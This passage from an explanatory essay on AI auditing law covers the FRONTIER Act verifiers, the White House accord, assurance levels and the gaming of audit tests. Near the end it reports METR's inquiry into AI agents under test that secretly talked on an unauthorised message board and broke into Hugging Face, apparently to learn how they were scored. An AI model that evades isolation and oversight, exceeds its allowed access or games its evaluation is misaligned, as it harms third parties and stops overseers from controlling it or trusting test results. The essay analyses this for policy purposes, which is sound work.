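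| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Congress sets the goal, and the verifier proposes measures for federal approval | Whether the framework and safeguards achieve the goal | Yes |

In the invented example, only the licensed verifier would have to ask whether 60 networks out of 100 was a sensible threshold.

### How much catastrophic risk is acceptable

The verifier's benchmark is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill sets no limit on deaths or on the chance of a disaster.

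Suppose, using invented figures, that a model will bring $50 billion of benefits and that a feared disaster would cost $1 trillion. A verifier who only compares expected values will pass the model if the chance of disaster is below 5%. One who puts the chance at 1% will calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the model, while one who puts it at 10% will calculate $100 billion and fail it. Both estimates might be defensible, because nobody has reliable data on how often such disasters occur.

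The definition would also allow a 4% chance of the disaster, since the expected loss is only $40 billion. A more useful model could be more dangerous and still pass, and the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. A verifier could use a less crude calculation, but the bill leaves that to the method the verifier proposes and the Under Secretary approves. This test is closer to a harm audit than anything in the state laws, though someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

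### Licensed private verifiers

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that licensing verifiers is better than putting detailed technical standards into law because private specialists have more expertise and capacity than a government department, and an incentive to compete. The department would only set the licensing criteria and step in when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Licensing is a good answer to the complaint that rules lag behind technology, because the Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete.

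Developers would choose their own verifiers, so competition could also reward lenient ones. To counter this, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer didn't make. That gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. But when nothing has gone wrong, the government may find it hard to tell that a verifier was too lenient.

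If a catastrophe happened, verifiers would be immune from lawsuits unless someone showed, by clear and convincing evidence, that their willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This immunity would remove the fear of lawsuits that worried Goodman and Tréhu, but that fear is also one reason financial auditors are careful.

It is also unclear what happens to a developer whose framework is inadequate. The bill's section on verifiers sets fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that don't hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its reports, but it lists no fine for poor safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. In less serious cases, much would depend on the Under Secretary's rules on when corrective action is compulsory, which haven't been written yet.

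Some states have also started work on licensing auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures and one from Virginia. The Coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures. California will convene working groups to set standards for verifiers and will bar anyone not on a state register from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law. The Coalition expects verifiers to check that companies follow the law and their own safety protocols, which is a compliance audit. A review by an "independent verification organization" therefore may not include a judgment of whether the safeguards are good enough.

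### The White House accord

While Congress considers the bill, the White House has sought voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 it unveiled an executive order and an accord with industry. Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

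The accord contained no dates. In early December the companies agreed some with the government's task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
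| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

All of this is voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

A company must hire its auditor a month before the standards are due. It could sign a contract in December and begin the audit in February. But accountants who follow the international assurance standard must establish that suitable criteria exist before they accept a job, and they couldn't do this for standards that hadn't been written. An auditor that helped draft the standards would later be assessing its own work, which the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers are meant to prevent.

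The commitments also don't define what the auditor should check. According to the headline of Stan's article, the auditors monitor model safety, but the list gives that job to the internal team. An auditor could check a company against its new internal standards, the accord itself or the framework the company already has to publish in California. The framework is the most practical choice for December because it exists. An auditor with no fixed benchmark could also use the month to look for dangers the standards should cover. That would be the best reason for hiring one first, but the list doesn't require such a search.

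Industry may eventually write a common benchmark. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. That would stop a company from choosing a threshold to suit one awkward test result, but the companies could still agree on easy thresholds together. The American standard for DNA software shows that a standard can demand little when it fits what the people it governs already do.

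### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) is the fullest proposal for what these auditors should do. Many of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work and would gain from more of it.

The auditors described in the paper would judge a company against its own policies, the relevant regulations and the industry's best practices. Best practice matters most here because it lets an auditor criticise a company for following a weak framework, although it doesn't help when the whole industry is careless. In the invented example, if every other developer restricted models that broke into 30 networks, the auditor could report that a threshold of 60 was laxer than industry practice.

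The paper also covers more kinds of harm than the state laws do. It includes deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. Its scope would include the chatbot that hurt 500 people one by one.

To show readers how far they can rely on an audit, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels:

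| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| 2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
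| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure how much an auditor has to take on trust, which a "pass" alone would not show. They also imply that no audit in the next few years could rule out deception by the developer. Goyal and colleagues' experiment suggested that catching a dishonest developer requires access to a model's internals. The paper recommends giving auditors that access where the level requires it, along with access to training processes, records of the company's computing use, governance documents and interviews with staff. Some auditors might have to read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

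A yearly audit wouldn't be enough, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them, and the paper warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire when they no longer held. The Illinois audit is annual, so by the paper's reasoning parts of each report could be out of date before the company publishes it.

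The paper warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and several of its proposed safeguards apply to the auditors themselves. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for studies of audit quality. A non-profit modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In Michael Power's terms, overseeing the auditors is another step in the regress of mistrust, but the studies of audit quality would at least produce evidence that outsiders could use.

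The paper also recommends protecting audit criteria from gaming. If the developer in the invented example knew which 100 networks the auditor would use, it could train its model to do badly on them. Keeping the test secret prevents this but makes the auditor's work harder for the public to check. These measures should make audits more honest and careful, but they can't determine which risks are tolerable. For that, the paper relies mostly on policies and practices that the companies themselves created.

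### The case for letting developers write the rules

The strongest defence of laws like SB 53 is that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma that governments may entrench bad policies by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious risks by waiting. California responds by trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify their claims. The evidence can later support stricter laws.

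This argument is persuasive about thresholds, since a legislature that had fixed a number in 2025 might already have had to change it. It is less persuasive about verification, because SB 53 requires no audit and gives the state only summaries of companies' own assessments. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. An audit requirement like Illinois's would fit their argument well, since it only checks a company's claims and doesn't limit its discretion.

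In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company has missed. But it warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended, that people's use of a system is hard to predict, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. An auditor who has to certify that safeguards are adequate will face all three problems. A compliance auditor can avoid them by confirming that the company ran the test it promised, but the result is only as informative as the test.

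Developers have begun to support audits. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for such a federal mandate, though OpenAI supports only parts of the bill. In return, the sponsors offer industry a "uniform national standard" instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. This would spare developers from preparing slightly different documents for each state, but it could also stop states, which have so far moved faster than Congress, from going further.

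### METR's investigation

None of these audit duties was in force in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills at the time. METR investigated the break-in and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) in August.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR also asked why they did it, and their main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers.

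METR started from the break-in and tried to explain it, whereas an auditor under the state laws starts from a developer's framework and looks for departures from it. METR's findings are about what the agents did and why, and they would be just as useful if OpenAI had never published a framework. In that respect the investigation resembles a harm audit, although it did not set out to measure the damage to Hugging Face or its users.

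### What a framework audit would have caught

A framework audit in the spring of 2026 might have prevented the break-in, but only if the framework had included a specific promise, such as that agents under test can't exchange messages. The auditor would also have had to test the isolation or read the agents' logs, since a company policy requiring isolation would have passed a review of documents alone. Such an auditor could have found the message board if it already existed at the time.

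The state laws make such a promise more likely but don't require it. A framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that they circumvent oversight. A developer could satisfy this requirement by stating in general terms that it monitors its agents. An auditor could then confirm that it does and report substantial compliance, even if the agents were still exchanging messages.

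The Illinois auditor must also assess internal controls and the authority of the senior staff responsible. This assessment might have been more useful than the comparison with the framework. An auditor could have exposed a weakness, without foreseeing the attack, by asking who could stop a test and how quickly that person would hear that agents were talking to one another.

A framework audit would probably not have discovered the agents' motive, because a framework would list "agents try to learn how we score them" only if somebody had already thought of it. The motive matters for preventing a repeat. If the agents had wanted the answers, the obvious remedy would be to guard the answers better. But they seem to have wanted to know how they were being scored, so the developer also has to consider what its training and tests lead them to pursue.

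METR's inquiry into the agents' behaviour doesn't establish whether OpenAI kept its promises. To collect a fine under SB 53 for breaching the framework, the attorney general would need to show that OpenAI had broken them. A framework auditor would be the right person to determine this after the event.

The incident also shows how narrow the states' reporting duties are. In all three state laws, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurt nobody would qualify only if it caused damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control alone would qualify. The Under Secretary could then order an extra assessment, and a verifier that concluded its earlier approval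 no longer held would have seven days to report it. This comes closer than any other duty in these texts to requiring an investigation like METR's.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A report that OpenAI had substantially complied with its own framework would not refute that allegation, because the framework itself might have been inadequate.
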